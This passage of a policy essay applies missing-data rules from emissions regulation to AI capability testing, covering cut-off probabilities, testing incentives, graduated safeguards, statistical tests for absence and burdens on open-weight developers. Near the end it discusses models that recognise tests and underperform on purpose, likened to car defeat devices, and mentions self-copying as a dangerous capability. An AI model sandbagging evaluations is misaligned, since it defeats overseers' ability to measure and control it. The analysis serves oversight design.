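The argument about months is weaker than it sounds because it affects both sides of the inequality. Suppose a missed capability would cause a loss of 50 over two years, and an equally capable open model will arrive after six months. Safeguards can then prevent only a quarter of the loss, 12.5, so if C stays at 1, the cut-off rises from 2% to about 7%. But much of C comes from blocked requests, and that part also ends after six months if the developer lifts the safeguards then. If C also falls to a quarter, the cut-off stays at 2%. The objection is therefore strongest against safeguards that are expensive to build or that stay in place after they have stopped being useful.

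Six months can also be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that well-run evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they place voluntary ones low on their scale of how extraordinary a measure is. A presumption would be close to what they accept if it led mainly to a test, but not if it kept models off the market.

### Would developers stop testing?

A default can become a substitute for the measurement it replaces. Under a presumption, a developer gains from testing only if

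chance of an accepted negative result × safeguard cost saved > cost of the test.

With the earlier figures, the left side is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than 2, so the developer tests. If the chance of an accepted negative is only 10%, the left side is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the developer saves money by accepting the presumption and learns nothing about the capability. The two sides are equal when the chance is 20%.

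A developer may have little chance of rebutting the presumption that its model has a capability. This matters less if the model probably does have it, because the safeguards are already on and a test would probably confirm the need for them. But if the chance is low because the regulator rejects sound evidence, or because there are too few auditors to examine it, harmless models stay restricted for no good reason. The carbon border levy created a similar problem for steel mills when verifiers were scarce.

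An untested model may also be more dangerous than presumed. If the default is OpenAI's "High" level and the model has reached "Critical", the developer will have inadequate safeguards and no reason to find out. Because AI capabilities have no known maximum, no default can completely protect against this.

A regulator therefore has to require the test as well as presume the result. American law does both for power plants, requiring them to run monitors and assigning values to the hours with missing data. A fine for not testing adds to the left side of the inequality, so in the example with a 10% chance, any fine above $1 million makes testing worthwhile. Raising the cost of the default safeguards would also work, but it would punish developers that, through no fault of their own, cannot get a test accepted.

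Developers that expect a good result have the most to gain from a test, just as importers have their cleaner suppliers verified. A developer's choice not to test is therefore evidence about its model. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a capability, and half of the 90 harmless ones take the test and pass. Of the 55 models left, 10 have the capability, so the probability that an untested model has it rises from 10% to 18%. A regulator can reasonably treat a rich developer's refusal to test as a reason for suspicion, but it should be slower to suspect one that cannot afford the test.

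### One switch for a whole regime

A power plant that overstates its emissions pays for some extra allowances and keeps operating, but crossing a capability threshold can have sudden, far-reaching consequences. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking ability in one of its models. OpenAI's policy calls for a halt to development at that level, so a regulator that presumed the capability after an inconclusive test could have stopped the company's research.

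The remedy is to attach smaller consequences to a presumption than to a finding, and to increase those consequences as p rises. The table below uses invented numbers for three levels of safeguard on the same model. The last column is the cut-off formula applied to the extra cost and extra protection of moving up one level.

| Safeguard | Cost if unneeded | Loss prevented if needed | Worth adding when p exceeds |
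|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of conversations | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Blocking requests about the hazard | 1 | 40 | 3% |
| Withholding the model | 20 | 50 | 66% |

Blocking costs 0.9 more than monitoring and prevents 30 more, so it is justified above a probability of 0.9 / 30.9, or about 3%. Withholding costs 19 more than blocking and prevents only 10 more, so it requires a probability of about two in three. Doubt alone would justify monitoring and perhaps blocking, but withholding would require something close to a positive finding. Anthropic took the middle option with Fable 5, blocking almost all biology requests so that it could release the model to users in other fields.

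This makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them. It also requires estimating how much each safeguard prevents, which is hard to measure.

### When the presumption applies to every model

If the cut-off is 2% and tests are weak, nearly every advanced model will be above it, so a label based on that cut-off will do little to identify the dangerous ones. Kaur makes the same point about red teams. If an attack method succeeds against 90% of hazardous models and 90% of acceptable ones, its result doesn't help testers tell which kind they are testing.

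Presuming a capability can be useful even if it provides no evidence that the model has it, just as requiring every driver to wear a seat belt is useful without predicting who will crash. The presumption is also more likely to be correct as models improve. *Safety Cases* argues that an AI system able to automate half of cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself online and earning money there.

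Presuming the capability produces information when developers rebut the presumption. If three of ten developers do so, the public has evidence that those three models lack the capability. If none can, the regulator should stop calling the safeguards a default for missing data and explicitly require them for all models of that size, so that legislators can debate the cost directly.

### Proving a negative

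Under the inequality, a developer has only to bring p below the cut-off. Critics sometimes object that a duty to prove a capability absent would amount to a ban, because a developer can never prove it. That objection holds if the regulator demands certainty, which the inequality does not require.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* gives a statistical test for absence, which it defines as a success rate below a stated safety threshold. If the threshold is 1%, a developer needs 299 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate is below it.

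Kaur's method shows how far a clean result should move a regulator's estimate. Suppose the regulator starts with p at 50%, and a skilled red team would get dangerous help from 90% of hazardous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign gets no such help, the odds of a hazard fall by a factor of nine, to 1 to 9, and p falls to 10%. A second independent failure lowers the odds to 1 to 81 and p to 1.2%, below the 2% cut-off.

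| Test | Success against a hazardous model | Success against an acceptable model | Clean results needed to get from 50% to below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating red team | 90% | 10% | 2 |
| Undiscriminating red team | 90% | 85% | 10 |
| Fixed list of prompts, common harm | 1% | 0.5% | About 780 |
| Fixed list of prompts, rare harm | 0.1% | 0.05% | About 7,800 |

Even an acceptable model would almost never get ten clean results in a row from the undiscriminating red team, so in practice the presumption could not be overturned. A regulator that accepted only such tests would be imposing an undeclared ban. For harms that appear once in 100,000 prompts, the fixed list would need about 780,000 prompts. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a feasible maximum and finds existing test suites adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

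These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If a model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose, every attempt fails for the same reason, so a thousand failures are little more evidence of inability than one. Kaur regards this as one way the method can break down.

Car regulators have faced this problem with defeat devices, which are parts or software that make a car cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. In 2015 the EPA found one in Volkswagen's diesel engines. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) proposes to adapt the enforcement methods that followed. Developers would have to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, models would be checked after release, and companies that deliberately built such a device would be liable whatever their excuse. The paper leaves open who should be responsible when a model learns the behaviour without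 anyone building it in.

This appears to be the closest anyone has come to proposing the emissions rules for AI, though it borrows from car inspection instead of the missing-data rules. The two approaches could be combined. A power plant has to discard readings from a monitor that fails its checks. Likewise, if a comparison showed that a model behaved differently under test, a regulator could discard its scores and treat the capability as untested until the developer found a test the model did not recognise.

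### Small and open-weight developers

The same presumption can burden small companies more than large ones. The test costs $2 million regardless of a company's size, but a small company may have less revenue at stake. If safeguards would cost it only $3 million, even a 50% chance of an accepted negative result is worth $1.5 million, so it would not test. It would keep safeguards that a larger rival with an identical model could remove.

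Safeguards are harder for open-weight developers to apply. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks argues that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply with uncertain rules by adding filters and suspending users, but a developer that has published its weights can do neither. In a policy brief from Stanford University, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues similarly warn that rules can look neutral and still put a heavier burden on open developers.

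Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost. He points out that outsiders can inspect an open model for hidden faults and run it without sending private data to its maker. By August 2025, developers had published over 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. If regulators presumed that models had capabilities nobody had found, many of these uses might depend on a few companies' paid services.

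Open release can raise or lower the cut-off, depending on how much it costs to withhold the model. Suppose the only available safeguard is not to publish, which costs 20 instead of 1, and open release makes a missed capability three times as harmful, so that L is 150 instead of 50. The cut-off is then 20 / 170, or about 12%, compared with 2% for the closed model. The regulator should tolerate more doubt about the open model, even though the danger is greater, because the safeguard costs so much more. If the model has few users and withholding it would cost only 2, the cut-off falls to 1.3%.

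Brooks would accept requiring developers of the most advanced models to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which is on the other side of the debate, similarly argues that rules governing only process, such as registering large models with the government, often have little downside, while rules restricting what developers may release require carefully weighing costs and benefits.

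A regulator could presume that an open-weight model has the capability only until someone tests it, and could pay for the test if the developer can't afford it. Early testing matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a company can add a filter to a closed model as soon as a test finds a problem but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.
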